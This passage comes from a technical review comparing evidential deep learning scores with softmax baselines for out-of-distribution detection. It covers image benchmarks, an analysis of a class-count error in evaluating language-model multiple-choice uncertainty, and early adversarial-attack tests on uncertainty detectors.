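| Posterior network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Evidential squared error | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Variational loss | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

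Bootstrap distillation had the highest average but beat the variational loss by only about half a point. On this dataset, more faithful uncertainty estimates hardly improved detection, as the defenders would expect. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage for distillation on CIFAR-100. Removing batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of hidden values, improved the prior network's low scores, so they may be due more to its architecture than to its loss.

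In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that epistemic uncertainty is the right goal for OOD detection. With unlimited training data, uncertainty about a model's parameters disappears, but inputs from other sources still exist. To test this, they put a Bayesian output layer on top of fixed image features and trained it to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was close to what an ordinary output layer achieves.

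Shen and colleagues assume the opposite, that with unlimited data the plausible models would agree on familiar inputs and still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Which assumption holds probably depends on the model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only a linear layer was uncertain, and enough familiar images can completely determine its weights. Large networks trained separately have more freedom to agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Where Li and colleagues are right, uncertainty that never vanishes is a flawed measure of ignorance, but that doesn't necessarily make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

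### A different question from the one asked

Li and colleagues' main argument also applies to softmax classifiers. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to assign, and feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different source. Both often indicate this correctly, but Li and colleagues describe common cases in which they do not.

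Familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so some uncertainty about the label is reasonable. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores distinguished these photographs from images from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Evidential networks are supposed to handle this problem by assigning strong evidence to several classes at once, but Li and colleagues did not test any, so their experiment does not show whether vacuity would do better.

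In other cases, a network assigns high confidence to an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. The features that separate cars from trucks don't necessarily separate trucks from dogs, and the training loss doesn't encourage learning any that do.

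As with feature collapse, no score computed from the logits can separate two images that produce the same logits. The argument therefore extends to evidential networks, but only experiments can show how often such overlaps occur and how much they matter.

Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on new object classes, textures and photographs of plants and animals. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, MSP also accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images. Maximum logit, entropy and energy all accepted more than 60%. Larger models did better. On the new object classes, energy accepted 77.8% of images with a ResNet-50 and 46.9% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet.

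The results of a test on text were even worse, but they are harder to interpret. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. These pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so they are not OOD under the benchmark's label-based definition. A detector that accepts them may be doing what its user wants, provided the model still classifies them correctly.

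Distance-based scores have a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and found that it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. A standard distance score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Shen and colleagues saw the same kind of overlap in a posterior network with a two-dimensional latent space. The density model worked as intended, but the encoder had placed OOD images among the in-distribution ones.

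To estimate how much of the problem comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ImageNet and OOD features to tell them apart. Even with the largest network, its AUROC on new object classes was more than five points below perfect. A nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, so they go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible. The experiment does show that much of the relevant information was missing or hard to extract, even for a detector that had seen the OOD data in advance.

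Modelling the density of the training data does not fully solve the problem either. The best score depends on the ratio of the familiar and unfamiliar densities, so even a perfect density model of the training data can rank inputs poorly. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855, because −2 and 2 get the same score. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 ranks larger values as more suspicious and comes close to the best possible AUROC, 0.921. This weakens the case for using density as evidence, although a model of familiar data may still be the best option when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

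Adding an explicit "anything else" class trains a network directly to detect outliers, but its success depends on the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers. Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the ten known classes.

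## Do evidential scores beat softmax baselines?

Critics of evidential methods mostly accept that a score can rank inputs well without measuring epistemic uncertainty. Only experiments can show whether evidential scores rank inputs better than softmax scores. Most published experiments don't answer this question because they change the network and the score at the same time.

### What a fair comparison needs

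An evidential network scored by vacuity may beat an ordinary network scored by MSP because the evidential loss produced better features, which would also improve MSP on that network. Or vacuity may capture information that MSP misses. To separate these explanations, researchers have to score both networks by MSP, entropy, maximum logit, log-sum-exp and vacuity. They can then measure the effect of training by comparing the networks under the same score, and the effect of the score by comparing scores on the same network.

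Entropy belongs among the baselines because vacuity might beat MSP but only tie with entropy, in which case logit magnitude may not have improved detection. Log-sum-exp and vacuity need separate entries only when evidence is computed with softplus or ReLU, because they rank inputs identically when evidence is exponential.

The networks should also share a backbone, the part that turns an image into features, and classify about equally well. Zhang and colleagues note that better classifiers are often better detectors, so a method tested on a stronger network can score higher because of the network.

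A fair comparison gives evidential scores and softmax baselines the same tuning effort and the same access to OOD images. Several earlier detectors used settings tuned on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore supplies separate validation images, and neither these nor its training outliers share classes with the test sets. In the first version of the benchmark, some training outliers came from the same classes as test images, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. The comparison also needs repeated training runs, because many of the differences between methods are smaller than one point of AUROC.

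### Softmax scores on OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 meets most of these conditions for scores computed from ordinary classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, three times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. For the full ImageNet, they used one pretrained ResNet-50, a deeper version. These are the AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the near or far test sets:

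| Training data | MSP, near | Maximum logit, near | Energy, near | MSP, far | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

On near inputs, the three scores are practically tied. Energy is within one point of MSP on every benchmark and slightly worse on three of the four. On far inputs, energy beats MSP on all four, by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100, 0.7 on ImageNet-200 and 4.2 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain is within the variation between runs, but the CIFAR-100 gain is several times larger than the standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6. Maximum logit is within 0.3 points of energy on far inputs for CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet.

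None of the benchmark's approximately 40 methods is a prior, evidential or posterior network. However, vacuity with exponential evidence would have the same AUROCs as the energy score on these classifiers, so it would bring no reliable gain over MSP on near-OOD inputs.

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted constant, closed about half of the gap between the softmax score MSP and energy on far inputs. It raised MSP's far AUROC from 85.2 to 87.6 on ImageNet and from 77.8 to 78.7 on CIFAR-100. Temperature-scaled MSP is therefore a better baseline for evidential methods than plain MSP.

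The choice of training often matters more than the choice among these scores. LogitNorm, a loss that divides the logits by their length, scored 92.3 on near inputs and 96.7 on far ones for CIFAR-10, without using outliers. On ImageNet, it scored 74.6 on near inputs, which was worse than plain MSP, and 91.5 on far ones. ASH, which prunes a trained classifier's activations before scoring, was the strongest score applied to the ordinary ImageNet classifier, at 78.2 and 95.7, but it was almost 13 points worse than MSP on near inputs for CIFAR-10.

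Outlier exposure raised AUROC on near out-of-distribution inputs to 94.8 for CIFAR-10 and 88.3 for CIFAR-100. Its training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes and resembled TinyImageNet, one of the near test sets, although the classes did not overlap. For ImageNet-200, its AUROC was only 1.5 points higher than MSP's on near inputs and was 1.1 points lower on far ones.

Zhang and colleagues planned a second version of the benchmark that would add object detection, segmentation and text. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses version 1.5.

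### GEM-FI and its missing baselines

Papers that introduce evidential methods usually compare them with other evidential methods. *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) reports better results on CIFAR-10 than eleven earlier methods, nearly all of them Dirichlet-based. Its network is a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation and three Dirichlet output layers (heads). A small router network sets each head's weight for each image. Another small network computes a learned "energy" from the features to adjust the class probabilities, and a separate density estimate scales the evidence down where training features are sparse.

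Training adds a Fisher information penalty on heads whose predictions are very sensitive to small changes in their logits. It also uses synthetic outliers, feature vectors drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to each class, so the method needs no real OOD images.

GEM-FI, using precision as the detection score, had an AUROC of 95.1 on SVHN (house numbers) and 89.1 on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. Re-EDL, the simplified evidential method, had 92.2 and 86.7. Both differences are larger than the variation between runs. But the Re-EDL figures match those that Chen and colleagues obtained with VGG16, an older network, so the two methods were probably tested on different backbones.

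The main OOD tables have no row for an ordinary cross-entropy network scored by MSP, maximum logit or log-sum-exp. The only softmax entry is a dropout network with an AUROC of 50.8 on house numbers and 44.9 on CIFAR-100, both no better than guessing. In 2018, Malinin and Gales's plain network reached 90.1 on house numbers with MSP.

A separate calibration table includes a temperature-scaled softmax network. Its mean AUROC over the two OOD sets was 82.1, compared with 82.3 for the original evidential method and 89.3 for GEM-FI. The first two are effectively tied, given a standard deviation of 2.2. However, the softmax network looks weak, because temperature-scaled MSP reached 88.1 on near-OOD inputs and 91.0 on far-OOD inputs in OpenOOD. The GEM-FI figure is also lower than 92.1, the average of its separate results for the two sets.

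Baselines for evidential methods vary just as much between papers. Mohammed and colleagues list an AUROC of 81.5 on house numbers for Sensoy and colleagues' method, while Shen and colleagues obtained 96.2 with an evidential squared-error loss, which is higher than GEM-FI's result. For posterior networks, they report 77.2 and 94.4, respectively. These gaps are larger than the improvements reported for most new methods, and they probably come from differences in backbones and training settings.

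One ablation supports the same conclusion. Adding only spectral normalisation to the original evidential method raised accuracy from 83.6% to 91.0% and AUPR on house numbers from 79.1 to 85.2. The full method reached an AUPR of 92.6, so spectral normalisation, which is unrelated to evidence, accounted for almost half of the AUPR improvement.

Synthetic outliers explain less of the difference in scores. Mohammed and colleagues found that adding them to Re-EDL's training raised its AUPR on house numbers from 89.9 to 90.7, and removing them from GEM-FI's training lowered its AUPR from 92.6 to 91.8. They did not test a softmax network trained with synthetic outliers, but OpenOOD includes one trained with the same kind. For CIFAR-10, it scored 87.7 on near-OOD inputs and 90.8 on far-OOD inputs, no better than ordinary training.

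### Results side by side

GEM-FI's most useful results for this question come from scoring one trained network in several ways. The table below combines these results with those from OpenOOD, Liu, Padhy and colleagues' 2022 tests of SNGP, and Chen and colleagues' tests of Re-EDL. All networks were trained to classify CIFAR-10, and figures are AUROCs in per cent. "Near" is the mean of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet for ResNet-18, and CIFAR-100 alone for the other backbones.

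| Training | Backbone | OOD data in training | Score | Near | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ResNet-18 | none | MSP | 88.0 | – |
| Cross-entropy | ResNet-18 | none | Energy | 87.6 | – |
| LogitNorm | ResNet-18 | none | MSP | 92.3 | – |
| Outlier exposure | ResNet-18 | real images | MSP | 94.8 | – |
| GEM-FI | ResNet-18 | synthetic features | Largest probability | 88.1 | 93.7 |
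| GEM-FI | ResNet-18 | synthetic features | Entropy | 89.0 | 94.8 |
| GEM-FI | ResNet-18 | synthetic features | Precision | 89.4 | 95.1 |
| Cross-entropy | Wide ResNet | none | MSP | 89.3 | 94.6 |
| SNGP | Wide ResNet | none | MSP | 90.2 | 96.0 |
| Re-EDL | VGG16 | none | Largest mean probability | 85.1 | 89.7 |
| Re-EDL | VGG16 | none | Vacuity | 86.7 | 92.2 |

The table has dashes because OpenOOD's main results average house numbers with three other far-OOD datasets. Its version of TinyImageNet also leaves out images that overlap with CIFAR-10, so the ResNet-18 rows are nearly comparable.

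When computed from the same network, evidential scores usually beat the largest probability. For GEM-FI, precision beat it by 1.4 points on both tests, and for Re-EDL, vacuity beat it by 1.6 and 2.5 points. SNGP's Dempster–Shafer score beat MSP by 2.4 points on house numbers. On the GEM-FI network, precision beat entropy by only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The 0.3-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.55 that Mohammed and colleagues report for precision on house numbers.

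Even precision's win over the largest probability depends on the version of the method. GEM-CORE, which has one Dirichlet head and no synthetic outliers, had an AUROC of 83.6 on CIFAR-100 with precision and 87.3 with the largest probability. On house numbers, precision was 0.4 points behind. The largest probability also had the higher AUPR on both sets. The extra parts of GEM-FI evidently made its precision more useful. Synthetic outliers were not the only reason, since without them GEM-FI's AUPR on house numbers was still 1.3 points higher with precision than with the largest probability.

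The training comparisons are less favourable to evidential methods. GEM-FI's best near-OOD score in the table is 1.4 points above MSP on an ordinary ResNet-18, but 2.9 points below LogitNorm, which also uses no real outliers. Re-EDL scores below a plain Wide ResNet on both tests, although much of that gap may come from the older backbone.

GEM-FI classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, much better than the 83.6% listed for the original evidential method but below the 95.1% for the ordinary ResNet-18 in OpenOOD. It took 50% longer to train per epoch than the density-aware evidential network that Mohammed and colleagues used as their main baseline, and about 20% longer to run at inference.

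They also report much better calibrated probabilities, but at least one figure cannot be right. They define the Brier score as the squared error summed over classes and averaged over images. GEM-CORE has a Brier score of 0.0127 and an accuracy of 93.3%. Each misclassified image must have a squared error of at least 0.5, since the best case is an even split between the true class and one wrong class. The 6.7% of images it misclassified would therefore give a Brier score of at least 0.033, even if every other prediction were perfect. One caption describes the scores as averaged over classes, which could explain the discrepancy but would make the comparison with other methods invalid.

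### One ImageNet backbone for every method

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, came closest to the comparison described at the start of this section. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 50 epochs with each of 18 methods, including Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network, the posterior network, SNGP and a cross-entropy baseline. They tuned every method on validation data and ran the best settings with five seeds. For methods that output a distribution over class probabilities, they tried up to fourteen scores, including vacuity, which they call the "Dempster–Shafer value", and kept the best.

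A detector based on Mahalanobis distance performed best at OOD detection, ahead of both evidential methods. It measures how far an image's features are from each class's average, adjusted for the features' spread. It had an unfair advantage because it was the only method fitted to examples of the test corruptions, and its lead disappeared when the corruptions became one level more severe. A shallow ensemble, which is a single network with several output layers, did best among the methods that output a distribution. A density estimate on spectrally normalised features did worst overall, with an AUROC of 0.675. Its design is similar to those meant to make evidence depend on distance.

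The OOD images in Mucsányi and colleagues' test were ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The corruptions reduced accuracy by 27% but did not change the correct labels, so the images would count as in-distribution under the benchmark's label-based definition of OOD. Zhang and colleagues ran a "full-spectrum" version of OpenOOD that adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the in-distribution set. A detector that flags corrupted images therefore does well in Mucsányi and colleagues' test but badly in this one. On ImageNet, the full-spectrum version lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0 to 60.8 and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2 to 72.3.

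The evidential network and the posterior network did stand out at another task, ranking a classifier's mistakes above its correct answers. Their AUROC was considerably higher than the cross-entropy baseline's, while most other methods were within 0.014 of it. But the two were also less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods. They also did worse than the others on accuracy after the most uncertain images were rejected, because that measure depends on how many mistakes a classifier makes as well as how well it spots them.

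The evidential network could not learn ImageNet with a maximum KL weight of 1, the value used in the original paper, so Mucsányi and colleagues used 0.001. A comparison that kept the original value would have severely understated the method's performance.

When the experiments were repeated on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, the methods often ranked differently than on ImageNet. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.5 or lower. It is therefore risky to assume that GEM-FI's lead would carry over to ImageNet, and Mohammed and colleagues limit their claims to small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR.

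### Large pretrained networks and other data

A better backbone can improve detection without any evidential training. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, and compared it with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size. The DINOv2 classifier was better at detecting both near and far out-of-distribution inputs, in the standard and full-spectrum tests. Evidential methods would need to beat MSP and maximum logit on features of this quality. Pandey and colleagues used a large pretrained network, but they compared evidential losses with one another and scored them all by the largest probability, so their experiments do not show whether evidential methods can do this.

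Tests on road scenes compare an evidential method with softmax scores more directly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) studies networks that label every pixel of a street photograph and should flag unexpected obstacles. Its seven baselines include maximum softmax probability, entropy, dropout and an ensemble, but neither maximum logit nor energy. The evidential method runs the network only once, yet it beat most of the baselines that need several runs. It did best with a strong extra segmentation loss on a convolutional backbone and a light one on a transformer, so matching a gain on another backbone might require new tuning.

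Evidential methods are attractive in particle physics because they are fast. An evidential network needs one run per jet (a spray of particles from a proton collision), and detectors at the Large Hadron Collider must select in real time which collisions to keep. In *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification*, Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained evidential networks to identify jets in three simulated datasets: two million jets in two classes; 880,000 jets from gluons, light quarks, top quarks, and W and Z bosons; and 125 million jets in ten classes.

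Like the ImageNet experiments, the jet experiments needed a weaker KL penalty. Khot and colleagues multiplied Sensoy and colleagues' schedule by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1, because the default did not always work best. They found several pitfalls in using evidential uncertainty to detect anomalous jets, and a way of computing uncertainty that worked better than the original formula. They compared evidential networks with ensembles and Bayesian networks, so the study is better evidence about whether evidential networks can replace those methods with less computation than about whether they outperform a softmax score.

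Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, question whether classifiers need specialised uncertainty losses. Their classifier uses only cross-entropy, a learned prototype for each class and temperature scaling. They list posterior networks and an energy score among their ten baselines. Over three seeds, the classifier matched or beat most of the baselines, with an AUROC of 0.802 for CIFAR-10. But its accuracy was at most 86.4%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 in OpenOOD has higher accuracy and AUROC. The result suggests that extra losses may not help a modest network, but it doesn't show how they affect a strong one.

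### When classes overlap

In theory, vacuity should have its greatest advantage over softmax scores when classes overlap, provided the network assigns strong evidence to each class that fits an ambiguous input.

Some results fit this prediction. In OpenOOD, energy's lead over MSP on far inputs was 0.7 points with 200 ImageNet classes and 4.2 with all 1,000, many of which are similar breeds or objects. Both comparisons used the same OOD test sets but different backbones. Temperature scaling closed about half of the larger gap, so we can't attribute all of it to class overlap, and energy had no advantage on near inputs. In Nandy and colleagues' networks, which were trained with outliers, mutual information clearly beat entropy when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution data. It had no lead when CIFAR-10 was in-distribution and TinyImageNet was the OOD test set, where both scores were already close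 to perfect. Results were mixed on Malinin and Gales's noisy digits, where differential entropy succeeded but mutual information failed.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested the assumption behind this prediction on real images. If a network separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity, its estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should often disagree. For example, an ambiguous but familiar photograph should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. The team computed both estimates for twelve methods, including the evidential and posterior networks. They used the average entropy of draws from the predicted distribution for aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information for epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

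Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the network has fewer of them to learn from. This unavoidable part was estimated by replacing the networks' aleatoric estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images, which gave a correlation with epistemic uncertainty of at most 0.45. Most of the correlation between the two estimates therefore comes from the methods rather than the images.

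This does not test vacuity, which depends only on total evidence, whereas mutual information also depends on how the evidence is divided among classes. But if a Dirichlet network gave ambiguous photographs strong evidence for several classes, their mutual information would be low and their average entropy high. The correlations suggest that trained networks rarely do this. One reason may be the KL penalty on evidence for classes other than the labelled one.

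A more direct test would compare vacuity with entropy on the same network, using photographs that people label differently as the in-distribution set and new classes as the OOD set. Li and colleagues came close with ambiguous ImageNet photographs, but they tested no evidential networks.

Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty in different parts of a network looks more promising. Mucsányi and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance from features in several layers and found that it was almost unrelated to human disagreement about the label. The distance also had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of the cross-entropy baseline. A system could use the distance to flag unfamiliar images and the softmax output to flag ambiguous ones, without a Dirichlet distribution.

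## Do the scores survive changed class counts and adversarial inputs?

In the image benchmarks, nobody designs inputs to fool the detector, as an attacker would, and each classifier has a fixed number of classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, produces ten logits for every input, familiar or not. When a language model answers multiple-choice questions, the number of classes varies, because some questions have four options and others have five.

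### Evidence for answers A to D

A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) turn such a model into an evidential classifier. They give it a question with lettered options, keep only the logits for those letters, and convert them to evidence with softplus. They then fine-tune the model with an evidential loss on questions with known answers. If the evidence for A, B, C and D is 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, adding 1 to each and summing gives a precision of 8. The mean probability of A is then (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5, and vacuity, the number of options divided by the precision, is 4/8 = 0.5.

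Classes such as "A" are placeholders whose meaning changes with each question, whereas an image classifier's "cat" class means the same thing for every photograph.

Sensoy and colleagues' loss puts no upper limit on evidence for the right answer, which can make a model overconfident when it has little training data. Li, Rügamer and colleagues therefore add an information bottleneck, a penalty that encourages the network to discard input information that doesn't help predict the label. Their method, IB-EDL, adds random noise to each logit before softplus, with the amount learned by the network, and averages the evidence over several draws. The penalty also discourages very large logits, which would produce very large evidence. IB-EDL adds less than 2% to the model's computation.

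IB-EDL improved calibration. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 8.3% with the standard evidential loss and 2.3% with IB-EDL. Accuracy stayed between 87.7% and 89.0%. IB-EDL had the smallest gap on four of the six question sets they tried. Evidential training also improved accuracy when they scrambled the labels of 30% of the training questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, accuracy was 57.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.4% with the standard evidential loss and 68.5% with IB-EDL.

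The OOD results looked even better. The models were trained on OpenBookQA, and the OOD inputs came from ARC-Challenge, the easier ARC-Easy, and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Vacuity from IB-EDL reached AUROCs of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.85, respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning, scored by the largest softmax probability, reached 0.63, 0.58 and 0.64.

Other researchers attach evidence to language models differently. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) derives it from passages a system retrieves to answer a question. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts trained models and reports that multiplying the logits by a single number was often enough to make them usable as Dirichlet parameters. The paper suggests this may reflect limitations in how evidential networks are currently trained.

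### A fifth option that did not exist

McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, nearly reproduced the IB-EDL results with the published code but not with an independent implementation. The results differed because the published code scored OpenBookQA with four classes but both ARC sets with five, although 7,750 of the 7,787 ARC questions have four options. The five-class setting appears to come from the code for an earlier method, Laplace-LoRA. A later method, C-LoRA, also uses it.

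Suppose a question from OpenBookQA and one from ARC-Easy each have four options and a precision of 8. Both should have a vacuity of 4/8 = 0.5. If the ARC question is counted as having five options and its precision stays the same, its vacuity rises to 5/8 = 0.625. A detector then ranks it as less familiar, although the model produced the same amount of evidence for both questions.

McNamara proves two propositions about such changes. In the first, every input gains m extra classes with no evidence, whichever set it comes from. If S is the precision and u the old vacuity, the new vacuity is

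(K + m) / (S + m) = u(K + m) / (K + mu)

The new score rises with u, and the formula is the same for every input, so the ranking of inputs does not change. With one extra class, an input with a precision of 8 scores 5/9 = 0.56 instead of 0.5, and one with a precision of 16 scores 5/17 = 0.29 instead of 0.25. AUROC and AUPR depend only on the ranking, so they stay the same.

The second proposition covers a change in K for the OOD inputs alone. If K rises in the numerator of vacuity while S stays fixed, the vacuity of every OOD input is multiplied by K_OOD/K_ID (5/4 here), and in-distribution scores stay the same. AUROC can then rise without any change in the model's predictions.

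A factor of 1.25 sounds too small to matter much, but it had a very large effect in McNamara's independent implementation with Llama3-8B. These are the AUROCs of vacuity:

| OOD questions | Standard EDL, five classes | Standard EDL, four classes | IB-EDL, five classes | IB-EDL, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.840 | 0.494 | 0.972 | 0.545 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.859 | 0.581 | 0.976 | 0.631 |
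| CommonsenseQA | 0.845 | 0.593 | 0.962 | 0.687 |
| MMLU Math | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 0.723 |

On ARC-Easy, detection fell from apparently excellent to about chance. On MMLU Math, a set of school and university mathematics questions that is further from the training data, the standard evidential network still had an AUROC of 0.898. The original work had correctly scored that set with four classes, and McNamara added the five-class version as a test. The CommonsenseQA results isolate the effect of class count less well than the others, because McNamara had to remove the questions whose correct answer was E to reduce the set to four options, which also changed the test set.

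Multiplying OOD vacuity by 1.25 raises AUROC by reversing wrongly ranked pairs of OOD and in-distribution questions, and it can reverse a pair only if the two precisions are within 25% of each other. In the table's ARC-Easy results for IB-EDL, 45.5% of all pairs were wrongly ranked, and the multiplication reversed most of them, about 43% of all pairs. The network must therefore have given similar precisions to a large share of the questions in both sets. This resembles Shen and colleagues' prediction for other evidential losses, that the loss largely fixes the precision in advance.

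In the published code, the extra class used the model's logit for the token "E", so it was not empty. Adding it raises vacuity only if E's concentration parameter is below the average of the other four. In the example with a precision of 8, that average is 2, so a fifth parameter of 2 leaves vacuity at 5/10 = 0.5 and a smaller one raises it. The overall effect was similar to that in the independent implementation. Correcting the class count lowered the AUROC on ARC-Easy from 0.855 to 0.546 for the standard method and from 0.961 to 0.596 for IB-EDL.

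McNamara repeated the independent experiments with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and found the same pattern. On ARC-Easy, the corrected AUROCs were 0.376 and 0.406, so the model was usually more certain about the supposedly unfamiliar questions than about the familiar ones.

### What the correction changes

The error does not affect accuracy or calibration on OpenBookQA, and McNamara's own runs confirmed that IB-EDL is well calibrated. It also does not affect the image benchmarks, where the class count is fixed.

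Its effect on comparisons between methods is harder to judge. The same setting can help some methods more than others, because the gain depends on how many pairs of questions have nearly equal precision, and that number differs between networks. This weakens McNamara's argument that comparisons within each paper are safe because every method used the same setting.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is especially doubtful. An evidential network gives the non-existent option a concentration parameter of at least 1, even with no evidence for it. In the example, this lowers the mean probability of A from 4/8 = 0.50 to at most 4/9 = 0.44, so an OOD question also gets a lower largest-probability score. Softmax has no such minimum, so a low logit for "E" would barely change its probabilities. When McNamara corrected the published code, the largest mean probability of the standard evidential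 network had AUROCs of 0.60 on ARC-Challenge, 0.55 on ARC-Easy and 0.65 on CommonsenseQA. Those are close to the published 0.63, 0.58 and 0.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. The evidential method's lead over softmax on these sets may therefore come entirely from the extra class. McNamara re-scored only the two evidential methods, so confirming this would require re-scoring the softmax baseline too.

Neither evidential method was consistently better than the other. IB-EDL kept a lead of five to seven points on both ARC sets in both implementations, but the standard method was ahead on MMLU Math. On CommonsenseQA, the correction reversed the order in the published code but not in the independent implementation. None of these rankings is reliable, because each result comes from a single training run and the AUROC of IB-EDL on MMLU Math differed by 0.142 between implementations.

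With matched class counts, vacuity also had little advantage over the largest mean probability on the same network. In the independent implementation, the two scores differed by less than 0.01 on every set for the standard method. For IB-EDL, vacuity was up to 0.026 better on the first three sets but much worse on MMLU Math, at 0.723 compared with 0.870.

The low corrected scores may not be failures, because OpenBookQA and ARC both contain school science questions, and there is little reason for a model that can answer both to flag either. McNamara suggests treating the ARC sets as near OOD, mathematics as far OOD, and a change in the number of answer options as a third kind of shift, in the task itself.

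That third kind has no simple remedy. If two questions each have 4 units of evidence in total, but one has four options and the other has five, their vacuities are 4/8 = 0.50 and 5/9 = 0.56, even though both counts are correct. A prior weight that did not depend on K would remove this difference, but a fifth option can also attract evidence of its own. Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln K, is not reliable either, because in the published code the extra class still raised the AUROC of normalised entropy by up to 0.311. McNamara recommends reporting both class counts and treating results with unequal counts as uninterpretable.

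### Early tests with adversarial images

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss L:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues tested their digit classifier and their five-class CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial inputs. As the perturbation size ε grew, all the networks made more mistakes. The dropout network classified more of the attacked digits correctly, but both it and the softmax network stayed confident in many wrong answers. The evidential network's entropy rose along with its errors. On this basis, Sensoy and colleagues described their method as more robust than the alternatives.

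The test was mild because the attack takes a single step and is designed only to change the predicted class, not to keep the network confident. Sensoy and colleagues measured entropy instead of vacuity, as they did in their OOD experiments, so the result does not show how an attack changes total evidence.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to recognise attacks. They reasoned that natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images and that adversarial changes usually push an image out of that part, which would make an attacked image a kind of OOD input. They trained one prior network on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and a second with fast-gradient images as additional outliers. They compared these with an ordinary softmax network scored by entropy and the same network with dropout.

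They count an attack as successful only if it changes the prediction and escapes detection. They set the detection threshold so that the share of successful attacks equals the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged.

Every network, including the softmax one, easily detected single-step attacks. But the softmax and dropout networks were almost useless against ten-step attacks, more than 90% of which succeeded even at small values of ε. This means the attacked images usually had lower uncertainty than the real ones. Attacks on the first prior network succeeded up to 80% of the time, and attacks on the one trained with fast-gradient images succeeded at most 15% of the time. When the attacker had to compute the attack on a different copy of the network, all four detectors did well, although the first prior network did worst.

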